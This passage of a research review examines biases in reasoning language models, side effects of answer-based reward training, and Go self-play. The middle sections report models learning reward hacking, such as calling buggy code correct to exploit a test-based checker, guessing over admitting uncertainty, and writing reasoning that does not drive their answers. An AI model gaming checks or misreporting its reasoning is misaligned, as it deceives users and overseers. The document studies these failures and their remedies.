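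The researchers then induced emotions in two ways. Telling Qwen3-4B to act as if it felt fear made it almost never gamble, whatever the payoff. Adding a pattern associated with fear to its internal activity made it more cautious, but it still responded to the payoffs. Both methods reduced its compliance with the axioms only slightly. A model can therefore reason consistently even when an emotion that should be irrelevant has influenced its decision.

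The written reasoning does not always determine the answer, either. When asked to choose between $20 and $30, Qwen3-8B wrote in its reasoning that it should answer "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, but then chose the $30.

### Weighing evidence and gathering it

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with four buttons. Pressing a button shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show it 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the biased button. Some buttons may be unavailable in a given round.

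Bayes' rule gives the best final guess. Each red multiplies the odds that a button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Five reds in a row on one button raise its probability from 25% to 86%, and a single green then lowers it to 56%.

The researchers compared players with near-optimal ones, which let them separate mistakes in weighing the evidence from mistakes in choosing which buttons to press. People named the right button about 61% of the time, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. The best quarter of the people did about 7 points better.

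More reasoning made models much better at weighing evidence but only slightly better at gathering it. The best reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing a conclusion from the presses they had made, but skilled people were still clearly better at choosing what to press. This may be because math training problems usually supply all the information needed, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

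Guiomar and colleagues also estimated how each player's beliefs developed during a game, using the rule

evidence now = (1 − m) × evidence before + new evidence

If m is zero, the player remembers everything accurately. A positive m means the player forgets earlier evidence, and a negative m means the player gives earlier evidence too much weight. With m = −0.2, for example, an observation has 2.5 times its proper weight five rounds later.

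In one game, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning kept favouring button C after the evidence had shifted to button A. With more reasoning, it switched to A. In most reasoning models, more reasoning brought m closer to zero and made the final guess follow the evidence more reliably. A later version of the study, *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs*, found that the internal activity of an open reasoning model followed the beliefs that the rule predicted.

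These changes made the models more human-like, whereas reasoning models were usually less human-like when choosing between gambles. Both results can be true because people play the button game well but choose poorly between gambles, judged by average payoff, so a model's resemblance to people is not a measure of its bias.

### Six biases in business decisions

The results are much less favourable for decisions that a model cannot reduce to a calculation. Kraishan took 30 vignettes from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases, and gave them to reasoning models and non-reasoning counterparts from four families. The experiment varied the thinking limit from zero to 8,192 tokens and used 12,350 model calls.

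The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their average score, ignoring the direction of each bias, was 0.031 higher (95% CI −0.010 to +0.074, p = .157), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The largest reduction within that interval, 0.010, is small compared with the counterparts' averages of 0.24 to 0.29 in three of the families, so a large overall benefit on these vignettes seems unlikely.

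The table gives the average score for each bias. A positive score means a bias in the same direction as the human one. Only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable across their five vignettes.

| Bias | What people tend to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Move estimates towards an irrelevant number | +0.163 |
| Availability | Judge events that come to mind easily as more likely | −0.035 |
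| Escalation of commitment | Persist with a course because they chose it earlier | −0.070 |
| Confirmation bias | Favour evidence for what they already believe | −0.139 |
| Framing | Choose differently when the same options are reworded | −0.336 |
| Loss aversion | Weigh losses more heavily than equal gains | −0.586 |

A reversed bias is still a bias if the cue should not have affected the answer. The framing score means that changing the wording moved the model's answers by about a third of the scale, in the opposite direction from people's. Anyone who knew this could still steer the model by choosing the wording. Reversals also make averages misleading. A model that scores +0.3 on one vignette and −0.3 on another averages zero, even though the cue changed both answers.

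The loss aversion score is harder to interpret because, as Kraishan notes, someone who maximises average payoff would produce the same reversal on these problems. If so, the two versions of each problem differ in a way that matters to such a person, and responding to that difference is not an error.

Longer thinking did not reliably reduce the size of the biases in any model, but the tests covered a limited range of thinking lengths. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437 to 620 tokens when thinking was on, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 whatever the token limit. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit, so changing the limit made little difference to them. With more thinking, the average scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 moved slightly further from the human direction.

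Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five vignettes, but the average reduction was 0.015 (p = .057), which would be less than a tenth of the bias.

### Stereotypes and the length of reasoning

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) asked models to pair words with social groups. In one test, a model had to put a man's or a woman's name next to each word about careers or family. The score is 1 if every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 if the pairings are balanced and −1 if they all go against it. The table shows the averages over 15 stereotypes.

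| Family | Without reasoning | With reasoning | How the two conditions differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 | Different models, GPT-4.1 and o3 |
| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 | Thinking switched off or on |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 | Thinking switched off or on |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 | Prompt asks for steps |

Bias fell clearly in Claude Opus 4.1 when thinking was turned on, but did not change significantly in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reduction was largest for well-known stereotypes, such as those linking race with guilt or men with careers, and there was none for skin tone or weight.

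Reasoning also did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups. The models still associated unpleasant things with neutral words such as "cause", which often appears near words like "damage". A likely explanation is that reasoning gives some models a chance to recognise stereotypes their developers trained them to avoid. It does not seem to remove learned associations in general.

A model can give an unbiased answer and still take longer to reach it. Lee and Lai (2025) counted the tokens that five models used while reasoning (*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026). For example, they told a model to put men in the category "career" and women in "family", or the reverse, and asked it to classify the name "Steve". Either instruction determines the correct answer.

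OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when a pairing went against the usual association, and the difference was significant in nine of ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences in eight of the tests. In the tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the pairing matched the usual association. Its reasoning often discussed bias, and it named the psychological test the task came from in 16% of cases.

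*When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) compares these token counts with the extra time people take to sort words into unfamiliar pairings. But *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li et al., 2026) found that reasoning models make a quick guess at the answer and tend to reason at length when later steps contradict it. If so, the extra tokens could come from the model correcting a stereotyped first guess rather than from greater prejudice.

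Unfamiliarity alone might also lengthen the reasoning. All five models used more tokens when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, a task that has nothing to do with prejudice against people. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) showed that familiarity also affects accuracy. Models decoding a cipher that shifts every letter by 13 places did worse when the correct answer was an unlikely sentence, even though the procedure was the same. They sometimes replaced an unusual word with a more expected one.

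McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found the same tendency in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare variants of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words. But it was still more accurate, and used fewer reasoning tokens, when the answer or the task was common. This result is two years old, so it is weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

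Refusals have a more direct effect on users. In Lee and Lai's tests, 85% of o3-mini's refusals came on pairings that went against the usual association, while 84% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came on pairings that matched it.

### Why do the results conflict?

Reasoning helped most where a model could calculate the right answer. It can compute average payoffs for the gambles and apply Bayes' rule to the button game, using methods that its training rewarded. No formula gives the right budget for a marketing campaign, so a model can only notice that a number in the prompt is irrelevant and ignore it. Training on mathematics may give it little practice at that, since most numbers in a mathematics problem matter.

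The way researchers score bias also affects the result. Suppose an ordinary model scores +0.1 and a reasoning model scores −0.2, where positive numbers mean bias in the human direction. The reasoning model is less biased if we count only movement in that direction, but twice as biased if we count movement in either direction. Knipper and colleagues found that two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models, which does not contradict Kraishan's finding of a reversed framing effect.

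When a score ignores direction, random variation cannot cancel out, so even an unbiased model gets a positive score. If answers on an 11-point scale typically vary by one step, averaging ten answers to each version would give a score of about 0.036 by chance alone. That is larger than the 0.031 difference between reasoning and ordinary models, so a small difference in how much their answers vary could produce or hide a difference of that size.

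The studies also use few distinct problems. Kraishan used five vignettes per bias, which leaves most of the individual reversals uncertain. Ge and colleagues asked each model hundreds of questions but used only three pairs of gambles, so the clear difference between reasoning and conversational models might not hold for very different gambles.

### Does the improvement come from thinking or from training?

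Researchers can measure the effect of deliberation by switching thinking on and off in the same model. Thinking helped Qwen3 choose between gambles and helped Claude Opus 4.1 avoid stereotypes, but it did not make Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.1 less biased in business decisions. These comparisons don't measure the effect of training, which is the same in both conditions.

Researchers can isolate the effect of training in the Olmo models because the Allen Institute for AI releases checkpoints from each stage. After pretraining, the reasoning versions of Olmo 3 are trained to imitate worked reasoning, then on preferences between replies, and finally with reinforcement learning. Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the last two stages on choices between gambles. When the probabilities were stated, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model already had the maximum d of 1,000 after the imitation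 stage, which left little room for later stages to improve it.

The researchers therefore suspect that imitation caused most of the difference between reasoning and conversational models. The conversational version of this model started as a copy of the reasoning version, made after the reasoning version's imitation stage. Further imitation training lowered the conversational version's d to 318. When the models had to learn the odds from past payoffs, the reasoning version's d rose from 21 to 1,000 during preference training, then fell to 702 after reinforcement learning.

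Other staged comparisons suggest that the final training stage can make models easier to sway. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) measured how strongly cues in a prompt affected Tülu and OLMo models before and after that stage. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases don't simply reflect a loss of ability, because the comparisons used only questions that both versions of a model answered correctly without the cue, and the models had not become reliably less confident on these questions.

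*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) likewise reports that the overall proportion of bias in Olmo-3-7B rose from 35.8% after the imitation stage to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Most of the increase was in biases the paper classes as shallow, while those it classes as deep stayed close to their level at the end of pretraining.

The final stage, reinforcement learning, did improve one kind of judgment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how well Olmo 3 distinguished good sources from bad ones. Its sensitivity to incoherent descriptions of methods fell from 0.44 to 0.39 during preference training, then rose to 0.53 after one round of reinforcement learning and 0.61 after a second. Its sensitivity to fabricated statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. A model can detect an incoherent method by following the argument, as it would check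 a proof, but a made-up figure may look plausible.

We cannot attribute all these changes to checkable rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' technical report, describes a reinforcement learning stage for the reasoning models that covers general chat as well as mathematics and programming, with some rewards supplied by another language model. Those rewards could have introduced biases that a verifier's would not. The Tülu comparisons better isolate the effect of checkable rewards because their final training stage is RLVR. A more decisive test would be to train copies of one checkpoint on the same problems with two different rewards, then measure their biases on judgments that neither reward covered.

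## What new errors does a reward for correct answers create?

Some open models became easier to sway during the training stage that rewards correct answers, though it is unclear how much the reward itself contributed. Researchers better understand several other side effects of the reward, such as that a model may learn to guess when it doesn't know, claim certainty, exploit gaps in the checker, or write reasoning that has no effect on its answer. A model could develop any of these habits even if nobody who wrote its training text had them.

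### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A student with a 20% chance of guessing correctly gains 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving the question blank. Guessing therefore scores better on average than "I don't know", however small the chance of being right.

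A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs 0.5 points and the chance of being right is p, a guess earns on average

p − 0.5 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above one third. The student with a 20% chance would now lose 0.2 points on average by guessing. In general, a penalty of t / (1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 points sets it at 90%.

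The same arithmetic applies inside GRPO. "I don't know" earns the lowest possible reward, so its reward can never exceed its group's average. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four refusals, three wrong guesses and one right guess. The right guess gets an advantage of 2.65, and each of the others gets −0.38. Training therefore discourages an honest refusal exactly as much as a wrong guess, and over many questions it rewards some guesses but never a refusal.

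Part of the problem starts in pretraining. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can make false statements even if its training text contains none, because some facts follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, for example, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but developers also want high scores on public tests, and nine of the ten popular tests the researchers reviewed gave no credit for that answer.

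### Problems with no answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this with unsolvable mathematics problems, which they made by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove or blur a necessary piece of information in competition problems. One original problem asks which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, if the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The answer is 7. Without the condition that the list starts at 1, other lists also fit. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

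After ordinary reinforcement learning, four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters declined fewer unanswerable questions than before. They declined at most 16%, and usually close to none, even though every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. The training covered only mathematics, but one of the three test sets contained factual questions, such as where all the aliens are.

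The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The three larger models now declined to answer 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, including the factual ones. The smallest model improved much less, to between 1% and 35%. Accuracy fell by 3 to 10 percentage points on 40 problems from an American mathematics competition. On a broader set of 500 problems, it fell in only one model, by 3 points.

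This reward mostly teaches a model to notice missing information. On solvable problems, "I don't know" earned nothing, the same as a wrong answer. A model that could not tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones would earn 0.1 on average by always declining and 0.9p by always answering, where p is its chance of solving a solvable problem. It should therefore answer whenever p is above 11%. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from faulty training data. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of the problems altered by o3-mini did not meet their standard for an unanswerable question, so training may sometimes have rewarded a model for saying "I don't know" to a solvable one.

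### How often do current models guess?

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. This is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and declines 15, its rate is 50%, although only 15% of its responses are false.

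The rates differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, both at high reasoning effort. We estimate a rate of about 69% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from its other results. At maximum effort it answers 68% of questions correctly, more than any other model, and its main score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 46. About 22% of its responses are therefore wrong, out of the 32% that are not correct. We cannot attribute the differences between models to RLVR, because the models also differ in size, training text and other training. But the differences do show that a leading model can guess less often than some of its rivals.

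Each wrong answer cancels out a right one in the main score, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. With this penalty, Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest main score, at 54, even though it answers fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1.

### Paying for calibrated confidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to state a confidence q along with each answer, and used the reward

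R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 20% chance of being right earns −0.6 on average if it claims to be certain, but 0.04 if it states 20%. For any chance p, the best confidence to state is p, and the average reward is then p². A model can therefore earn more by finding answers that are more likely to be correct, as well as by being honest about the ones it has.

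A common alternative penalty for poor calibration, the logarithmic penalty, can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than an honest attempt. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would receive 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They first removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table shows accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers by confidence.

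| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model with the ordinary reward was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, so its confidence scores must have been close to 100% for almost every answer. The combined reward almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. Calibration also improved on other tests, but remained poor.

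When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, accuracy was 0.2 points lower on mathematics and 1.6 points lower on other subjects than with the ordinary reward. A version first trained to imitate written examples of how to analyse uncertainty had the best calibration, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues suspect that the imitation stage made the model forget other skills.

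A simpler reward can make a model too cautious. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on about 70% of the problems it answered, so answering everything would earn points on average as long as the penalty stayed below about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, the model kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, it learned to decline almost every problem, including those it could have solved. The best strategy at that penalty would still be to answer problems it was at least 90% sure of, but the model did not learn to pick them out.

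Several methods from 2026 try to avoid this collapse. KARL, a method by Gao and colleagues that Bottman and Oblomkov describe, first lets the model explore and only later teaches it when to decline, because a fixed reward made models decline too often early in training. Another method, by Pan and colleagues, bases the reward for declining on how often the model's sampled answers are correct.

### Is this the same as human overconfidence?

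People are often overconfident too. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that people who give a range for an unknown quantity usually make it too narrow, which they attributed partly to anchoring on the best estimate. Paying people by a rule that rewards honest confidence did not eliminate the error. A reward of the same type nearly eliminated overconfidence in Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, though the model was trained on 20,000 questions.

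The difference suggests that the model's overconfidence had another cause. Guessing was the best way to earn the ordinary reward, and the model stopped claiming certainty when doing so lowered its reward. A closer human parallel is a student bluffing in an exam. Kalai and colleagues point out that outside school, students learn the value of admitting doubt because making up someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment, whereas developers judge models mainly by exam-like tests.

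The reward is not the only cause of overconfidence. On HotpotQA, the pretrained Qwen model was right about 40% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.53, so its average stated confidence was already around 93%. This overconfidence may come from training on text by people, who rarely write down how unsure they are, but the experiment did not test this.

What a model writes about its confidence can also differ from the probabilities it assigns. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, whose probabilities for multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. We would expect next-token prediction to produce good calibration at the first stage. A model can therefore assign probabilities that match its accuracy and still write "I am 95% sure" because that is what people write.

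### Learning the checker's flaws

Reward hacking is learning to exploit flaws in a checker instead of learning the task. Software tests can miss faults, so passing them doesn't prove that a program is correct. If a checker rewards the verdict "correct" whenever the tests find no fault, it also rewards that verdict for programs whose faults the tests miss.

Bottman and Oblomkov built this flaw into a training experiment. They showed two small models Python functions, half of which contained a bug, and asked whether each function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward b, while answering "buggy" earned r only if the model also supplied an input on which the function failed. For example, one function calculated a term of an arithmetic sequence but used n − 2 instead of n − 1. The input (1, 5, 2) exposes the bug, because the function returns 7 when the correct answer is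 9.

If the model finds a working input with probability p, reporting a bug earns pr on average, while calling the buggy program correct earns b every time. Honest reports should therefore survive training if

pr / b > 1

One of the models found a working input in 73.5% of its attempts, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b. The results fitted the prediction fairly well. Both models almost stopped reporting bugs when pr/b was 0.95 and reported them reliably when it was 2.

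Too large a reward for reporting bugs made the models more likely to call any program buggy. At a ratio of 3, they caught about nine in ten buggy programs but recognized only about half of the correct ones.

The researchers found the same threshold in logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, where they could repeat the runs more often. No run that started above the threshold ended in bluffing. Runs that started slightly below it could recover, because practice improved the model's honest attempts. At a ratio of 0.95, honest answers first fell in all four runs and then returned to between 68% and 85%. In four comparison runs, the researchers rewarded honest answers at random instead of checking them, at the average rate that checked answers received at the start. All four ended in bluffing. Since the average reward was initially the same, the check helped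 by rewarding improvement.

The bluffing models still had the relevant knowledge. Before training, the researchers had found a pattern in the model's internal activity that differed between statements that follow and statements that do not. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing, the same pattern still correctly ranked a random pair, one of each kind, 92% to 99% of the time. These models gave false answers despite internal evidence for the true ones, whereas a model that has copied a popular myth may have no better answer to give.

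These models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code result comes from a single run. Bottman and Oblomkov tested each model only on the kind of task it had trained on, so we don't know whether the bluffing carried over to other tasks. Overconfidence did carry over in the other experiments. Rewarding correct answers on HotpotQA worsened calibration on unrelated tests, and training on mathematics made models stop declining factual questions.

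### Right answers with idle reasoning

Rewarding a model for its final answer does not directly reward it for using the reasoning it writes first. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use this reasoning. They cut off a model's reasoning after each token, made the model answer immediately, and measured how likely it was to give the same answer as with the full reasoning. If that likelihood is the same no matter where the reasoning is cut, the model had in effect chosen its answer before it began to reason.

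They also measured whether the reasoning is complete enough for someone else to follow. They removed the answer from the text and asked another model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out, once with the original question and once without. If the reasoning is complete, GPT-4o-mini should reach the same answer both times.

In the main experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with RLVR on 40 kinds of puzzle. The reasoning's influence on the answer fell in 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell in 17. In 18 of the 40, the reasoning ended up with little or no influence. On matrix manipulation, for instance, the model's accuracy rose while its written steps shrank to a vague plan. But in geometry, it learned to write out slopes and line equations that led to the answer.

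Both measures rose reliably only in puzzles where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of the other puzzles without reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On puzzles where the reasoning had ended up both unimportant and insufficient, direct answers were about as accurate or better. The reasoning probably hadn't damaged these answers, but it would have misled anyone who read it to find out how the model reached them.

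This might help explain why longer thinking often fails to reduce bias. If a model has settled on an anchored or stereotyped answer, writing more text that doesn't influence the answer can't correct it. However, the puzzles did not test for such biases, and a 3-billion-parameter model may not solve them the way a large model works through a difficult proof.

### Is the reward to blame, or learning from verifiers?

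Changing the reward or the training problems reduces most of these errors, which suggests that they are not inherent in learning from a verifier. Adding a calibration term to the reward reduced false certainty, and adding unanswerable problems to the training restored refusals. Yu and colleagues found that rewarding influential and sufficient reasoning, in addition to correct answers, improved both measures while matching the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. Training first on a few good examples of reasoning also helped.

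Tu and colleagues argue that such side effects are "neither inevitable nor unique to RLVR". In their tests, an instruction-tuned model with 14 billion parameters left 1,136 factual questions unanswered. A version trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 left 102, and a version trained with reinforcement learning left 103. The results were similar at 32 billion parameters. Imitation alone can therefore make a model attempt nearly every question. However, DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through reinforcement learning, so the models that imitated it may have learned behavior that a reward first created.

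The effect on calibration also varied. DeepSeek-R1 left 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3. But on the questions both models attempted, R1 was more accurate and had a lower calibration error (0.32 versus 0.50).

The logic puzzles are the clearest evidence that the reward causes the bluffing. Both possible answers to these puzzles have a proof that a program can check. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded only answers with a valid proof, the model stayed at least 90% honest throughout training. The bluffing appeared only when they also rewarded one of the answers without proof.

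Many tasks have no complete check for correctness. A reward based on software tests inevitably rewards some programs with faults that the tests miss. Developers can raise the reward for finding a bug, but too large a reward makes the model report bugs in correct programs. To set the reward well, they need to know which answer the checker cannot verify and how often the model's honest attempts succeed.

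## Does self-play free a model from human habits?

Software tests check only part of what a program does, but the rules of a board game determine the result of every finished game. A program that plays against itself can therefore get a reliable reward without human ratings or an answer key. Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, provides the clearest test of how self-play affects human habits. DeepMind trained one superhuman Go program using human games and another without them.

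### Learning Go with and without human games

DeepMind first trained AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, to imitate expert players by predicting their moves, then improved it through games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves with only the rules built in. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that DeepMind did this because human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

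Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a loop:

1. A neural network takes in the board and outputs a probability for every possible move, along with a forecast of who will win.
2. A search runs 1,600 simulations from that position, concentrating on promising moves. It usually arrives at stronger moves than the network alone.
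3. The program plays both sides of a whole game in this way, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its forecasts closer to the actual results. The better network then guides the next round of searches.

Nothing in the loop compares a move with what a person would have played.

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. This score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. In a separate comparison, two changes to the design improved AlphaGo by about 600 points each on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning.

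Two other comparisons are fairer. The researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted 54.3% of professional players' moves, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and had some hand-designed features. But AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0, so starting from imitation did not stop self-play from going far beyond human play.

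AlphaGo Zero did not become steadily less human as it improved. The 40-day version correctly predicted 51.3% of professional moves, slightly more than the three-day version. The 40-day version's larger network may explain the difference, but we should also expect a strong program to agree with professionals wherever they have found the best move.

### Human patterns without human teachers

Go has hundreds of standard corner sequences, called joseki, which players learn from books and teachers. AlphaGo Zero discovered several of them by itself. After 47 hours of training, its most frequent corner sequence was one that is also common among professionals. Later, it more often played a variation that professionals had not known.

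AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, so it must have rediscovered human joseki on its own, presumably because they work well under the rules of Go. It also made some human mistakes without copying them. After three hours of training, it concentrated greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. A habit that a model shares with people may therefore come from the task, even when the model could easily have copied it.

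AlphaGo Zero did not learn everything in the order people do. Human beginners learn early about ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in training.

The joseki that AlphaGo Zero dropped are better candidates for inherited habits. A professional plays too few games to measure the effect of one early move, so players can end up copying moves based on reputation. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes an opening move that was popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. After the celebrated player Go Seigen called it poor in 1996, professionals soon stopped playing it. He may have been right, but the players who followed his verdict showed prestige bias. AlphaGo Zero could instead compare moves over millions of games.

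### How professionals changed their play

Baker and Hui (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, reported that Go players of all levels were trying new moves and re-evaluating centuries of knowledge. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, measured how play changed across 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to compare each move's chance of winning with that of the best alternative.

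The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Players also made novel moves earlier, where a novel move is the first one that makes a game different from every earlier game in the researchers' data. Before superhuman programs arrived, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points.

Players had not simply memorised the programs' moves. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and among moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game is new. However, the quality ratings came from KataGo, so if it undervalues some kind of position, players who learned the same mistake from similar programs would look better than they are.

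Other measures make AlphaGo's arrival look less like a sudden break. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the fates of different groups of stones depend on one another. Since 2016, professionals have left more conflicts between interdependent groups unresolved than their predecessors did, approaching the level of Leela Zero, a program that learned by self-play. But the rise began after 2008, when weaker programs were already improving, so AlphaGo cannot have started it.

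Beheim compared the first two moves of 118,348 games played since 1600. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then the rate of change fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The measure compares each period with the one before, so the rate would fall whether players had settled into new habits or gone back to their old openings.

### Do people keep what a machine discovers?

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with a task in which players made ten moves through a network, gaining or losing points on each move. The best strategy was to accept several early losses of 50 points to reach repeated gains of 400. The task exploits a human bias, because people tend to avoid such losses and take the largest immediate gain.

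The machine players learned from their own scores, without human examples. They too took immediate gains for a while before finding the better strategy, so this human-looking error can arise without imitating people.

The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three of the first-generation players were machines. Participants in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. In the second generation of the populations with machines, 90% of participants chose a machine.

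In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used the machines' strategy in every later generation, but in the other six it died out. Only one of the 600 people in the human-only populations discovered it. Many people in the mixed populations also understood the strategy, since roughly 30% to 50% of each later generation described it in writing.

An earlier experiment found a much shorter-lived effect. Brinkmann, Gezerli and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, made an algorithm the second player in chains of eight. On networks where avoiding losses lowered players' scores, the next person scored about 31 points more than people in the same position in human-only chains. The person after that scored 13 points more, a difference that could be due to chance, and later players gained nothing. Among solutions with the same score, people copied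 less from those that involved large losses.

The 2022 participants each saw only one earlier solution, and the algorithm was only about as good as a person. In the 2025 experiment, people could compare scores and pick a teacher, and the machines were far better. A simulation in the 2025 study suggests that the choice of teacher matters, since machines brought no lasting benefit when learners chose teachers at random. Like gnome sort, the machine's strategy was hard for people to discover and lasted where learners could see who was doing well.

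### Weaknesses that self-play never punished

Self-play corrects an error only if an opponent exploits it during training, and every opponent is a version of the same program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for errors that this process had missed. They trained an adversarial program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself.

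The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into leaving a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture. Even when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, it lost 72% of the time. Yet amateurs can beat the adversary, which otherwise plays badly. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. Rock-paper-scissors has the same circular structure. A player who learns only to beat its current self may move from rock to paper to scissors and back without becoming hard to beat. *GARIP* (2026) reports that ordinary self-play struggles in games where strategies cycle like this but does well in one without such cycles. Its remedy is to tie the learner to a running average of its past versions to keep it from forgetting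 how to answer old strategies. This would not help against a strategy that none of those versions played.

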